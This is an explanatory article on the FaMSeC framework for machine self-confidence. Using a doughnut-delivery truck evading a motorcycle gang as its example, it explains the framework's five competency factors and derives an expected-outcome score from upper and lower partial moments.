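# Factorized Machine Self-Confidence: How an Autonomous Agent Scores Its Own Competence on Five Factors

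## What problem does machine self-confidence address, and where did the idea come from?

Machine self-confidence is an autonomous agent's own estimate of its ability to achieve an assigned goal, allowing for uncertainty about the world, itself and its own reasoning. The term refers to a computed score and doesn't imply that the agent has feelings. Since 2016, a group of engineers, most of them at the University of Colorado Boulder, has developed a framework for producing such scores called factorized machine self-confidence (FaMSeC). It splits the estimate into five factors: the agent's interpretation of the user's command, the validity of its model of the world, the quality of its planning algorithm, the results it expects, and its past performance. The work comes out of robotics, where the typical user is a supervisor who decides whether to send a robot on a job but didn't build it and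 isn't trained to inspect its software.

That supervisor can err by sending out a robot that will fail or by holding back one that would have succeeded. In *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, the longest account of the framework, Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) argue that such mistakes happen because people are poor at inferring what a machine can do and the machine usually has no way to work out or report its own limits.

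On the human side, they quote the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who remarked in 2023 that people who see someone do one thing quickly judge what else that person can do, and that this habit fails with AI systems. It works on people because human abilities tend to go together. Someone who drives a van across an unfamiliar town can almost certainly read a diversion sign, slow down for ice and ring the depot when a bridge is shut. A planning program that has steered a truck across the same town may have none of those abilities. Its success is evidence that conditions that day fell within what its designers had assumed, or that the truck was lucky. For example, a truck that should have been caught gets through if its pursuer's engine fails, and an observer who sees only the arrival cannot tell that it was lucky.

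Licensing rules rely on the same habit. The University of Colorado Boulder's *User-Adaptive Assurances for Enhancing Trust*, a project description from four of the framework's developers, points out that people get permission to operate complex systems after rather sparse tests. Examiners couldn't test a person in every possible scenario, and they already have some trust in people. Certifiers of machines can't rely on such trust, and they must also account for software that behaves differently from run to run. In the University of Colorado Boulder's *Solving AI's (over)confidence problem*, Ahmed observes that a person asked to do a task generally knows whether they can do it, and that nobody programs machines that way.

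Much of the existing research on making autonomous systems less opaque leaves open whether an agent can do its job. Methods for explaining an agent's decisions usually assume that it can, and describe why it chose each step. Formal verification can prove that a design has certain properties, but the proof is of little use to a dispatcher with no technical training on the morning of a delivery. In *Factorized Machine Self-Confidence for Decision-Making Agents*, Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2018) conclude that judging competence at run time is so laborious that people should delegate this job to the agent as well. That is a bold step, since an agent with a poor grasp of its task may also be a poor judge of itself. The agent's self-assessment is meant to serve as an assurance, the field's term for any property or behaviour of a system that raises or lowers a user's trust. Israelsen and Ahmed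 (2017) survey assurances in *Dave...I can assure you...that it's going to be all right*. An assurance that lowers trust can be useful, for example when it leads a supervisor to call off a hopeless mission.

### The delivery truck and its decision process

A deliberately simple delivery task illustrates the framework. An autonomous truck must carry doughnuts across a road network while a motorcycle gang roams the same roads and will steal the cargo if it intercepts the truck. Unattended ground sensors give some indication of where the gang is. At each step, the truck's software picks one of five actions: go straight, turn left, turn right, go back or stay put. Some routes take longer but help locate the gang before the truck commits to a path, while faster routes don't provide that information. A human dispatcher, who has no detailed knowledge of the truck and no control over its driving,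 decides beforehand whether the run goes ahead.

Engineers commonly write such a problem as a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of sequential choice with four parts. The states are the possible situations, here the pairs of positions of the truck and the gang. The actions are the five moves. The transition probabilities, $P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$, give the chance of each next state given the current state and action; "Markov" means that these probabilities don't depend on anything earlier. The rewards assign a number to each combination of state and action. In the nominal version, the truck receives −100 for every step on which it is neither caught nor at the goal, −1000 if the gang catches it, and +1000 for reaching the goal.

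A truck that spends six steps on the road and then arrives ends with +400. If the gang catches it after those six steps, it ends with −1600. If it arrives after ten steps, it ends with zero. Israelsen and colleagues say they chose the figures arbitrarily, for illustration, but the figures affect behaviour considerably. Ten steps spent dodging the gang carry the same penalty as a capture, so an agent that maximizes this reward will take risks to arrive early. The 2018 paper has an earlier version of the problem, in which an unmanned vehicle escorts a VIP convoy away from a pursuer and the penalty is only −1 per step, rather than −100. Delay matters much less in that version, since a vehicle could spend a thousand steps on the road and still break even.

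Strictly, the problem is an MDP only if the sensors reveal the gang's position at every step. If the coverage has gaps, the agent must plan using probabilities of where the gang might be, which requires a partially observable MDP, a harder class of model. The developers use the simpler MDP.

What the agent needs is a policy, a rule that says which action to take in each state. It ranks policies by the total reward they can expect to earn, with later rewards counting for less:

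$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is at least 0 and less than 1. With $\gamma = 0.95$, a reward of +1000 ten steps away counts as about 599 now. The optimal policy is the one with the highest value from every state.

A solver is the algorithm that takes an MDP and returns a policy. One exact method, value iteration, begins with a guess at the value of every state. It then replaces each guess with the best sum the agent could get there of immediate reward and discounted future value:

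$$V(s) \leftarrow \max_a \left[ r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s') \right]$$

It repeats this until the numbers settle, and they are guaranteed to settle on the right ones. Each sweep has to go through every state and every action, which is manageable on a small map. In the developers' largest randomly generated networks, which have 35 intersections, the truck and one gang can occupy 1,225 pairs of intersections. But a second gang raises the number of combinations to 42,875, a third raises it to about 1.5 million, and real tasks have far more variables than that.

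Approximate solvers avoid the full sweep. Monte Carlo tree search, which the developers use most, starts from the truck's current state. It tries an action, simulates what might follow for a fixed number of steps (the depth), and uses the rewards to update its estimates. After a set number of simulations, it picks the action that looks best. A third setting controls how often it tries neglected actions instead of returning to promising ones. More simulations make the estimates steadier, and more depth lets the search look further ahead. At a depth of three, no simulation reaches a goal six steps away, so the search cannot distinguish a road towards the goal from a road away from it unless it has a rough estimate of what lies beyond that depth. With good settings and enough time, the method can get arbitrarily close to the optimal policy, but a truck waiting at a junction has limited time.

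### Limits on the agent and on its designers

Herbert Simon called this predicament bounded rationality, meaning that any real decision-maker reasons with limited computing power, information and means of acting. Israelsen and colleagues apply the idea to both the agent and the people who design it. Designers cannot think of everything, so they build on assumptions. In the delivery example, they considered things such as how the truck normally moves and how the gang normally behaves, but they may have missed others, such as the effect of freak weather on the sensors. The agent should do about as well as its designers intended while the assumptions hold, but its performance can drop sharply when one fails, and no one can guarantee in advance that all of them will hold.

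It is also hard to tell from outside which changes to a task matter. A truck that can deliver doughnuts can very likely deliver bread or medical supplies by the same roads, because the cargo doesn't make the task harder. But if its designers never allowed for constraints such as saving fuel, avoiding potholes or keeping strictly to the speed limit, its past deliveries may be poor evidence that it can meet them. A dispatcher may well think the change of cargo is the bigger one.

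Israelsen and colleagues prefer to look at the consequences of all the agent's assumptions together, by comparing its predicted results and behaviour with what someone requires of it. The alternative is to list the assumptions and have the software monitor each one, as in a method called assumption-alignment tracking. They object that a sophisticated agent relies on a very large number of assumptions, and that checking them could require more computation than making the decisions. A broken assumption also often only changes the odds of a given result.

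### Who judges, and against what

The *agent* is the set of algorithms, models and data that makes the decisions, including its approximations but not the vehicle. One agent could run on a fleet of identical trucks and, with some adaptation, on a drone. The *context* is everything else that bears on the task: the particular road network, the starting positions, the hardware, and changing conditions such as traffic, humidity or the temperature of the onboard processor. An overheating processor is therefore a change of context, even though the dispatcher sees a truck making worse decisions.

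An *outcome* is any result that somebody cares about, such as the delivery time, the number of damaged doughnuts, or the truck's courtesy to other road users. The *evaluator* is whoever judges the agent. In the example, this could be the dispatcher, the bakery's owner, a systems engineer or a city official, who will each want different things. It could also be software, including the agent itself. The evaluator's requirements are set out in a *competency standard*, a benchmark for outcomes or behaviour, such as a minimum total reward, an acceptable rate of successful deliveries, or a maximum number of police tickets. An *indicator* is a function that turns the margin between the agent's performance and such a standard into a score. The score should be higher the further the agent exceeds the standard.

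Outcomes are random, so the indicator has to evaluate a whole distribution of possible results. The score applies only to a particular combination of agent, context and standard. Israelsen and colleagues give an example of such a statement: in this configuration and on this network, the truck can evade the gang over a range of 80 km with 200 kg of doughnuts, at no more than 50 km/h, provided the sensors operate between 0 and 30 °C. This is much more useful than "the truck is reliable", and it shows how much someone must specify before "competent" has a definite meaning.

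The standard comes from outside the agent, so the agent cannot raise its score by lowering the standard. This partly addresses the worry about self-assessment, but the agent can still misjudge whether it will meet the standard.

### Design margins and the probability of success

These scores follow the same reasoning as safety factors in engineering. A crane that lifts ten tonnes on a cable that can bear thirty has a safety factor of three. Engineers rely on that margin because they never know the load or the strength of the steel exactly. They are more confident in a design when the margin is larger and less confident when the uncertainties are greater. Israelsen and colleagues want a decision-making agent to assess itself in a similar way, by computing the margin between what it can deliver and what the evaluator demands, given how uncertain the task and its own reasoning are.

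The Kalman filter, a standard algorithm for tracking a moving object from noisy measurements, is a precedent for a machine that reports its own error. It produces an estimate of the object's position and a matrix that describes how far off the estimate is likely to be. Engineers can check that matrix against simulations in which they know the true position, and against real sensor data. Israelsen and Ahmed (2022), in *A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment*, offer the filter as their model for an agent with a correct sense of its own limits, but they say the analogy holds only if the score reflects how well the agent's models, data and approximations fit the task. That condition is hard to meet. The figure for the crane's cable comes from pulling real cables apart, whereas the truck's margin comes largely from simulations that run on the truck's own model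 of the roads and the gang, so errors in the model make the margin wrong too.

The probability of success alone does not show how much margin a delivery has if the model is wrong. Suppose a delivery succeeds when its total reward is at least zero, and the gang catches the truck one time in ten on each of two road networks. On the first network, an uncaught truck arrives after nine steps and finishes with +100. On the second, it arrives after three steps and finishes with +700. Both deliveries have a 90% chance of success. Now add two steps of traffic that the model left out. An uncaught truck on the first network then finishes with −100, so that delivery always fails, while an uncaught truck on the second still finishes with +500. An engineer would have had more confidence in the second delivery from the start because of its larger margin.

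The probability can also be unreliable because of how the agent computed it. An agent may arrive at 90% with a thorough solver and a well-tested model, or with a search that it had to cut short and a model that someone guessed at. Israelsen and colleagues (2018) therefore define machine self-confidence as an agent's perceived ability to achieve its goals after accounting for uncertainty in its knowledge of the world, in its own state, and in its reasoning and execution. They note that recent neuroscience models of human confidence also involve second-order reasoning, that is, uncertainty about one's own uncertainties.

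A strict Bayesian could include all of this in the probability by averaging over every doubt about the model and the solver. That seems right in principle, at least for the second point, but few agents could do the averaging in practice, and a single number would also hide the cause of the trouble. A low probability may mean that the road network offers no safe route, in which case the dispatcher should cancel, or that the solver needed another minute, in which case the dispatcher should wait. This is a large part of the case for using several scores.

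### From hand-set values to five factors

The term "machine self-confidence" dates from 2015, when Hutchins, Cummings, Draper and Hughes published *Representing Autonomous Systems' Self-Confidence through Competency Boundaries* in the proceedings of a human-factors conference. As Israelsen and colleagues describe it, the scheme alerts a user to gaps in the system's abilities during a task. Experts who know the design set the confidence values by hand, and a graphical display shows them to the supervisor, so a supervisor without a designer's experience can draw on the designer's judgement. But the experts have to set the values beforehand for each situation the system might meet, so the scheme is weakest in situations nobody foresaw. Hutchins and colleagues also covered perception, which FaMSeC has so far set aside. FaMSeC scores decisions and mostly assumes that the agent's sensing is reliable.

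The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) held a symposium on the subject the same year, *Self-Confidence in Autonomous Systems*. Its eight papers show how loosely the field then used the term, with topics ranging from robots that pick parts out of bins to adaptive flight control and language understanding. One of them, Kuter and Miller's *Computational Mechanisms to Support Reporting of Self Confidence of Automated/Autonomous Systems*, replaces the expert's judgement with a search. Their method, counter-planning, takes a finished plan, looks for contingencies that would defeat it, and tests whether repairs to the plan can get round them. For the truck, it would check whether another road leads to the goal if the gang blocks the bridge. The more such threats a plan can be repaired to withstand, the higher the self-confidence. This is close to the idea of a design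 margin, but the method depends on a fixed store of knowledge about the domain, so it suits only environments that people already understand well.

Sweet, Ahmed, Kuter and Miller took a more general approach in *Towards Self-Confidence in Autonomous Systems* (2016). Their planning agent considers the probability that its task will succeed and how sensitive that probability is to the uncertain data behind it. For example, the agent has first-order uncertainty because the gang may turn left or right at the next junction. It has second-order uncertainty about whether the even odds it assigns to each turn are accurate, since they might be based on months of observation or on no data. Israelsen and colleagues regard both this work and Kuter and Miller's as more abstract versions of their own. Neither work defines formal indicators for the separate sources of uncertainty or specifies a standard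 to compare them against.

The five factors came later, around 2016, in a workshop paper by Aitken, Ahmed, Lawrence, Argrow and Frew, *Assurances and Machine Self-Confidence for Enhanced Trust in Autonomous Systems*. The paper assigned a factor to each main component of a planning agent, starting with the interpretation of the command. It also gave a way to compute one of them, the score for expected outcomes, from the rewards that an MDP agent can predict for itself. The main difference from the approach of Hutchins and colleagues is that the agent can score a new delivery that no one has rated in advance, although an expert still decides what to measure and how.

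The 2018 paper added a method for a second factor, solver quality. The method compares the agent's solver with a better-resourced one. Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues presented the work at a conference in July 2019 as *Machine Self-confidence in Autonomous Systems via Meta-analysis of Decision Processes* (later papers cite the proceedings as 2020). By the 2022 summary, Israelsen and Ahmed still had methods for only these two factors. They developed both methods by assuming that everything upstream was ideal, including that the agent understood the command perfectly and had a perfectly accurate model. Meanwhile, others extended the outcome score. In *Generalizing Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Conlon, Acharya and colleagues applied self-assessment to a simulated aircraft whose model of the world is a neural network that learned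 from data. *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment* (2022) showed human operators the outcome score before a simple navigation task to test whether it affected their performance and trust.

An article of more than sixty pages by Israelsen and colleagues, circulated from 2024 and dated 2025 in *ACM Transactions on Human-Robot Interaction*, gathers all this into one account. It is the source of the formal definitions of competency, standard and indicator. It also contains the fullest derivations of the outcome and solver scores, and the first detailed discussion of how an agent might compute the remaining three.

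## What does each of the five factors measure?

Between the dispatcher's request and the end of a delivery, the truck's software goes through five steps. It first parses the command, which means turning a request such as "get these to the shop quickly and don't get robbed" into a goal and a set of rewards. It then needs a model of the task, whose states, actions and transition probabilities describe the roads and the gang. A solver takes the model and the rewards and returns a policy. The software can simulate that policy to predict how the delivery might go, and then the truck carries it out. Finally, the software records what happened. FaMSeC attaches one factor to each step, so a low score also shows which part of the process to look at. The developers changed their symbols between the 2018 paper and the 2025 article:

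| Step | Factor | Symbol in 2025 | Symbol in 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parse the command | Command interpretation | $I_A$ | $x_I$ |
| Model the task | Model validity | $I_M$ | $x_M$ |
| Solve for a policy | Solver quality | $I_S$ | $x_Q$ |
| Predict the results and act | Expected outcome | $I_O$ | $x_O$ |
| Record what happened | Past performance | $I_H$ | $x_P$ |

### A failure for each factor

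Command interpretation measures how well the software has turned the user's intentions into a task specification. Israelsen and colleagues give the example of a natural-language interface that translates a request into a reward function. The competency standard would be a demonstration of understanding, such as showing that the rewards rank possible journeys in the same order as the user would. The truck's nominal rewards fail this test for some dispatchers. A truck that arrives safely after thirty steps ends with −2000, while one that the gang catches after two steps ends with −1200. The rewards therefore rank the capture higher, even if the dispatcher would rather have the doughnuts late than not at all. The other four scores could still be high. The map may be accurate, the solver may maximize these rewards perfectly, most simulated runs may exceed the required total, and the truck may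 have a good record from working for a user who cared only about speed.

Model validity measures whether the agent's models and data represent the real world well enough. Its standard is a threshold for how closely the model's predictions must match what the agent observes. Suppose the gang buys faster motorcycles and can now cross two intersections in a step, but the model allows only one. Sensor readings from the previous night would then show moves that the model rules out. The dispatcher's wishes haven't changed, and the solver still finds a good policy for the model it receives. The simulated deliveries look as safe as before because the simulated gang still crosses at most one intersection per step. The truck's past deliveries also went well, since they took place before the gang bought the new motorcycles.

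Solver quality measures whether the approximations, and any learning, that the agent uses to turn a model into a policy produce a good enough solution. Israelsen and colleagues liken this minimum standard to the tolerance within which a numerical calculation must settle before an engineer accepts the answer. In practice, they compare the agent's solver with a trusted solver, a reference method with more time or computing power than the truck has. For example, the truck's search may stop early with a safe eight-step route when a longer search would have found an equally safe four-step one. The truck then finishes with +200 instead of +600. If the dispatcher requires a total of at least zero, every simulated run passes, and only the comparison with the trusted solver reveals the wasted time.

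Expected outcome measures how favourable the whole range of possible results is under the agent's policy, judged against the range of results the evaluator will accept, such as arrival within a time limit without capture. If the gang is waiting on the only road to the shop, even the best possible policy for a perfectly accurate model leads to capture. The truck's good record elsewhere in town would not reveal this. In their 2018 paper, Israelsen and colleagues compare solver quality to an athlete's ability, and expected outcome to the athlete's view of how the game will end. A very able athlete may be so far behind that winning is nearly impossible. A weak athlete may also be too naive to judge the likely result, in which case the forecast deserves little trust.

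Past performance measures how well the agent can be expected to do, judging by earlier attempts at the same or similar tasks, including deliveries of other goods and attempts by other agents. An agent can use this record even if it never updates its model or its policy. In an example from the 2025 article, fuel prices are high, so the gang saves petrol by waiting in ambush at places that are hard to escape from. The truck's designers didn't foresee this, and its model includes only a gang that gives chase. If the gang hasn't yet tried an ambush on this network, the sensors have picked up nothing unusual and the simulations look fine. But another company may already have lost several vans this way, and its experience should lower the truck's score. Earlier attempts can also show that the truck is safer than its model predicts, for example if the gang saves fuel by giving up each chase after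 a fixed number of steps.

The standard for past performance is the vaguest of the five. Israelsen and colleagues describe it as a set of thresholds for how much different kinds of experience should count towards the present task. Such thresholds would determine whether a bread delivery is relevant to a doughnut delivery, but not how many successful deliveries make a good record.

### What an agent achieves and how it achieves it

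Israelsen and colleagues separate expected outcome, which concerns *what* the agent achieves, from the other four factors, which concern *how* it achieves it. They argue that earlier work on competency mostly dealt with one or the other, and that a full self-assessment needs both. A dispatcher deciding on a single delivery mainly needs the expected outcome. The other four factors help in judging whether to believe that forecast, and they help an engineer improve a truck that keeps failing.

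The four "how" factors evaluate the process that produces the truck's driving, from the parsed command to the record of past runs. The word "how" is slightly misleading because it could also refer to the truck's manner of driving, which belongs to expected outcome. If the bakery wants the truck to stay out of certain streets or keep at least four intersections away from the gang, those are results that someone can observe and set a standard for.

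The article doesn't keep the two groups entirely apart. One of its examples of a "how" question is whether the truck attempts manoeuvres to evade the gang, which sounds much like keeping four intersections away. According to a footnote, the division isn't exclusive. For instance, a study of solver quality may show the highest total reward that any available solver can reach on a given network, which is information about what the agent can achieve. The distinction is probably best taken as a reminder to check both the forecast and the process behind it.

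### Three pairs that are easy to confuse

Model validity and solver quality are hard to tell apart in agents that learn, because the definitions of both mention training data. In the 2025 article, model validity measures whether the model is good enough. Solver quality measures whether the solver had enough suitable data to find a good policy, assuming the model is good enough. Suppose the truck learns its policy by practising in a simulator. If it has practised only a few hundred journeys and still drives poorly in the simulator, solver quality should be low, and more practice would help. If it has practised millions of journeys and drives superbly there, but the simulated gang behaves nothing like the real one, model validity should be low, and more practice wouldn't help.

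Command interpretation and expected outcome both involve the user's wishes. Command interpretation compares the agent's specification of the task with what the user wanted. Expected outcome compares the results the agent is likely to get, given the rewards it is maximizing, with a standard the evaluator sets separately. An agent can understand a request perfectly and report that it will almost certainly fail, or misread a request and still be likely to meet the standard. For example, the dispatcher may prefer late doughnuts to none, while the truck hurries and risks capture. If the standard covers only total reward, the expected-outcome score will not reveal this misreading. If the dispatcher also sets a maximum capture rate, the score will fall whenever the truck's haste makes capture too likely. So a carefully chosen standard can expose some misreadings, but only those that affect a result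 it includes.

Past performance and model validity can draw on the same delivery logs and still differ. Suppose the gang caught the truck on ten of its last twenty runs, and the model had predicted capture about half the time. Model validity should be high because the model fits the evidence well, but past performance should be low. The reverse can happen if a truck succeeded twenty times only because the gang's engines kept failing, which the model never allowed for. Israelsen and colleagues distinguish past performance from model validity and solver quality in two ways. Past performance judges the model and the policy together by the results of real attempts, while the other two scores judge them separately. It can also take in related tasks and other agents' attempts, while the other two apply only to the task at hand.

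### How the scores should respond to changes

Before working out any formulas, the developers wrote down how sensible scores should react to five changes in the task. The 2018 paper gives these expected scores for the vehicle that escorts a VIP, on a scale from −1 (no confidence) to +1 (complete confidence). The 2025 article covers the delivery truck and gives only the direction in which each score should move. The truck succeeds if it reaches its goal within a set time without being caught. It plans with Monte Carlo tree search, and it records its experiences but does not use them to update its model.

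| Change from the nominal task | Expected effect (2025) | Expected value (2018) |
|---|---|---|
| First attempt, with rewards that match the supervisor's preferences perfectly | Command interpretation higher, past performance lower | Command interpretation 1, past performance 0 |
| Rewards uncertain, and poor results on the same network before | Both lower | Command interpretation 0, past performance below 0 |
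| Model divides time and space more finely | Model validity higher | Model validity approaches 1 |
| Solver uses more samples | Solver quality higher | Solver quality approaches 1 |
| Vehicle must visit an extra location first | Expected outcome lower as the location gets further from the goal or the time limit gets shorter | Expected outcome falls as the location gets further from the exit |

These entries are expectations that aren't based on experiments, and the 2018 paper calls them "notional". They are still useful as requirements for the later formulas. For example, a solver-quality score that fell as the solver improved would clearly be wrong, and Israelsen and colleagues list agreement with these trends as one goal for their solver score.

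The first two rows show the difference between an agent with no record and one with a bad record. On the 2018 scale, past performance is zero, or neutral, for a first attempt and negative after earlier failures. The 2025 article uses "lower" for both. A dispatcher would want to know which case applies, since a trial run with cheap cargo may make sense for an untested truck but not for one that keeps getting caught. The second row also combines two causes. In the 2025 version, the supervisor responds to the earlier failures by changing the instructions, which the software could misread, so command interpretation falls as well.

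The row about a finer model holds only if the added detail is correct. A model that divides each road into ten segments can describe a chase more precisely than one that records only intersections, but the extra segments don't correct a wrong value for the gang's speed. With that error, there is no reason to expect model validity to approach 1. Israelsen and colleagues note that the solver may also need more samples or more time to find a good policy with a finer model, so solver quality can fall unless the truck gets more computing power.

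More samples should improve the policy, which can also change the expected outcome because the agent predicts its results by simulating that policy. But the solver has other settings, and more samples cannot make up for a search that is too shallow.

The extra stop makes the task harder, and a shorter time limit makes the standard stricter. Either change should lower the expected outcome even if the software works as well as before. The stop would probably also affect the solver, because the truck's best move would depend on whether it has visited the extra location. The model must include that fact in every state, which doubles the number of states from 1,225 to 2,450 on the developers' largest random networks with one gang. The table lists only the factors that each change affects most directly.

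### Which scores an agent can already compute

The 2025 article gives a complete method for computing only two of the factors, expected outcome and solver quality. Israelsen and colleagues explain that factors are harder to compute when they concern earlier stages of the decision process. Once the agent has a policy, it can simulate deliveries, count the rewards and compare the results with a standard. The choice of states, actions and rewards comes earlier and depends on the user's wishes and the designers' judgement, and there is no obvious way to put a number on how well a model captures those.

 

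Model validity is the most developed of the three remaining factors. Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2024), in *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment*, proposed a score that compares each new observation with the model's prediction, and tested it on simulated and real robots in navigation tasks. Conlon, Acharya and colleagues, in *Competency self-assessment for a learning-based autonomous aircraft system*, also count model validity among the three factors that a standard MDP agent with a model can evaluate numerically. The 2025 article still lists it with the factors that need more work, partly because a truck has no observations to compare before its first delivery on a new network. The developers have so far made proposals for command interpretation and past performance, but have no complete method for computing either score.

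## How does an agent score the outcomes it expects?

The expected-outcome score compares the results an agent predicts for itself with the results an evaluator will accept. Israelsen and colleagues consider but reject using the value function, $V(s)$, for this comparison. For an agent that plans with an MDP, $V(s)$ gives the total discounted reward it can expect from each state, and many solvers already estimate it to choose between actions. Under that approach, an evaluator would set a minimum value for each state and call the agent competent if its own values never dropped below that minimum.

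### What the value function leaves out

Someone would have to set all those minimum values. The developers' largest random networks have 1,225 states, so a separate minimum for each of the five actions in each state would require up to 6,125 values, many of them for situations the truck will never meet.

The value is also only an average. Suppose one policy always brings the truck to the shop after eight steps, for a total of +200. A second policy gets it there in four steps on 80% of runs, for +600, but on the other 20% the gang catches it after four steps, for −1400. Ignoring discounting, the second policy's value is also +200, though most dispatchers would see a large difference between the two. The average doesn't show the spread of results, the worst case or any skew. It also combines the gains from fast arrivals with the losses from captures, so nobody can tell from the average how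 much each contributed.

The scale of the rewards is also arbitrary. If the designers double every reward, the truck will drive exactly as before, but all its values will double, and a positive minimum becomes easier to meet. Israelsen and colleagues extend this point to adding a constant to every reward, but that leaves behavior unchanged only if all runs last equally long. If the truck's run ends when it reaches the shop, an extra penalty on every step would make it hurry more.

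Discounting also changes what a threshold means. Under the nominal rewards, arrival after ten steps gives an undiscounted total of zero, but with $\gamma = 0.95$ the total is about −204. A truck would have to arrive within seven steps for its discounted total to reach zero. The dispatcher has no reason to care about this difference, because the discount factor is there to help the solver.

Israelsen and colleagues describe built-in rewards as tuning knobs that designers adjust until the agent behaves acceptably. The final numbers may mean little to anyone else. The truck already has a policy when someone assesses it, so the evaluator can judge the results by a different measure that no solver has to maximize.

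### A second utility, for the evaluator

The 2025 article calls this measure a *meta-utility*. It is a function $M(O, O^{des})$ of the outcomes $O$ that the agent produces while maximizing its own rewards, and of the outcomes $O^{des}$ that the evaluator wants. The agent uses it to report on itself, not to choose actions. Israelsen and colleagues set two requirements for a good meta-utility.

It should rise when the policy improves. In their notation, for any two policies $i$ and $j$,

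$$V^i \geq V^j \iff M(O^i, O^{des}) \geq M(O^j, O^{des})$$

Engineers can therefore test the score by taking an agent they know to be competent, spoiling its policy on purpose, and checking that the score falls.

Taken literally, though, the requirement is too strong. A measure that ranks every pair of policies in the same order as $V$ cannot add anything about risk to that ranking, and risk was one of the main reasons for wanting a second measure. For example, a policy that always delivers after nine steps averages +100, which is less than the risky policy's +200, but a cautious evaluator could still prefer it. Israelsen and colleagues say only that the two measures should "ideally" agree. A weaker condition seems more sensible, namely that a policy should score at least as high as another if it is at least as likely to reach any given total reward. Their eventual formula satisfies this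 condition.

The second requirement is that people should be able to make sense of the score. Setting $M = V$ would satisfy the first requirement at once, but people don't usually judge gambles by their averages. The best-known account of how they do judge them is cumulative prospect theory, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1992. It departs from the standard theory of rational choice in three ways. People measure results as gains or losses from a reference point, rather than as final totals. They usually give losses more weight than gains of the same size. And they overweight the probability of extreme results while underweighting that of middling ones. As a meta-utility, the theory looks like this:

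$$M_O = \int_{z<l^-} v\;dw(F) \;-\; \int_{z>g^+} v\;dw(1-F)$$

$z$ is a result, such as the total reward from one delivery, and $F(z)$ is the probability of getting that result or a worse one. The function $v$ converts a result into a perceived gain or loss, and $w$ converts true probabilities into perceived ones. Results below $l^-$ count as losses and results above $g^+$ count as gains. Both limits are usually zero. In each integral, $dw$ is the perceived probability of results close to $z$, and the minus sign is needed because $1 - F(z)$ falls as $z$ rises. If $v$ and $w$ leave their inputs unchanged, the expression reduces to the ordinary average.

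Prospect theory is hard to use directly because $v$ and $w$ vary from person to person, and finding them would require testing each dispatcher with a series of gambles. So the developers borrowed a simpler measure from finance, where Denisa Cumova, Fred Viole and David Nawrocki had argued for judging investments by measuring their upside and downside separately.

### From simulated deliveries to a score

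The agent first needs a measure of results where higher is always better. For the truck, this is the undiscounted total reward from a delivery. The evaluator then chooses a minimum acceptable result, $z^*$. Gains and losses could have separate limits, as in prospect theory, but the developers use one number for both.

Next, the agent simulates its policy many times on its own model of the roads and the gang. Each run is random, so the $N$ runs give a range of totals, $z_1$ to $z_N$. The agent computes how far the results exceed the minimum on average, and how far they fall short of it:

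$$\text{UPM} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max(z_i - z^*,\, 0) \qquad\qquad \text{LPM} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max(z^* - z_i,\, 0)$$

UPM and LPM stand for upper and lower partial moment. Both are averages over all the runs, so failed runs count as zero in the UPM and successful runs count as zero in the LPM. A high UPM can therefore come from frequent successes or from a few large ones.

The ratio UPM/LPM is 1 when the two sides balance, falls towards 0 as shortfalls dominate, and grows without limit as they disappear. The last step squeezes this ratio into a range from −1 to +1:

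$$I_O = \frac{\text{UPM}^k - \text{LPM}^k}{\text{UPM}^k + \text{LPM}^k}$$

If a task is equally likely to end at +25 or −5 and the evaluator requires at least zero, the average excess is half of 25, or 12.5, and the average shortfall is half of 5, or 2.5. The ratio is 5, and with $k = 1$ the score is $10/15$, or about 0.67.

The constant $k$ sets how sharply the score changes as the ratio moves away from 1. The same task scores 0.38 with $k = 0.5$, 0.67 with $k = 1$, and 0.92 with $k = 2$, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing $k$. The developers illustrate the function with $k = 1$, and the examples below use the same value.

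The formula solves the rescaling problem. If the designers double all the rewards and the evaluator doubles $z^*$, both partial moments double and the score stays the same. The formula also gives different scores to the two policies that have the same value. The policy that always delivers after eight steps scores 1, since its reward never falls below zero. The risky policy has an average excess of 480 and an average shortfall of 280, so it scores 0.26.

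But the average still matters a great deal. The difference UPM − LPM always equals the average result minus $z^*$. With $k = 1$, the score is therefore

$$I_O = \frac{\text{average result} - z^*}{\text{average distance from } z^*}$$

So the score is positive exactly when the average result is above the minimum, and negative exactly when it is below. The spread of results affects only how far the score is from zero, so an evaluator who looks only at the sign learns no more than the undiscounted average would show.

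The score also keeps less of prospect theory than its motivation suggests. It has a reference point and treats gains and losses separately, but it weights them equally and does not distort probabilities. A more general form of the ratio raises distances above and below the minimum to different powers, and Israelsen and colleagues note that it includes typical prospect-theory utilities as special cases. They use the same power for both so that the units match. If a dispatcher felt losses twice as strongly as gains, the ratio in the example would drop from 5 to 2.5 and the score from 0.67 to 0.43.

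### Different prospects with the same score

Many different sets of results can produce one score. In each row below, the minimum acceptable result is zero:

| Possible results | Chance of meeting the minimum | UPM | LPM | $I_O$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +25 (chance 0.5) or −5 (0.5) | 50% | 12.5 | 2.5 | 0.67 |
| +1 (0.9) or −3 (0.1) | 90% | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| +9 (0.25) or −1 (0.75) | 25% | 2.25 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
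| +1 (0.99) or −99 (0.01) | 99% | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0 |

The score alone isn't enough to choose between the second and third tasks. Both score 0.5, but the second nearly always succeeds and the third usually fails. A dispatcher who only wants the doughnuts to arrive should prefer the second, while a gambler might prefer the third because its rare success is so large.

Under the formula, zero, the middle of the scale, means only that the average result equals the minimum. An agent could know the odds of the task in the last row perfectly, be 99% sure of success, and still report zero. Israelsen and Ahmed's survey of assurances reports that Matthew Aitken, who proposed a scale from −1 to 1 in 2016, took zero to mean total uncertainty.

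Another problem is that even a small shortfall can produce a score of −1, the bottom of the scale. The score is −1 whenever no run beats the minimum and at least one falls below it. A truck that always arrives after eleven steps misses the zero mark by only 100 points, but it scores −1, the same as a truck that the gang always catches. Israelsen and colleagues interpret −1 as certainty of falling far short of the standard, and +1 as certainty of greatly exceeding it.

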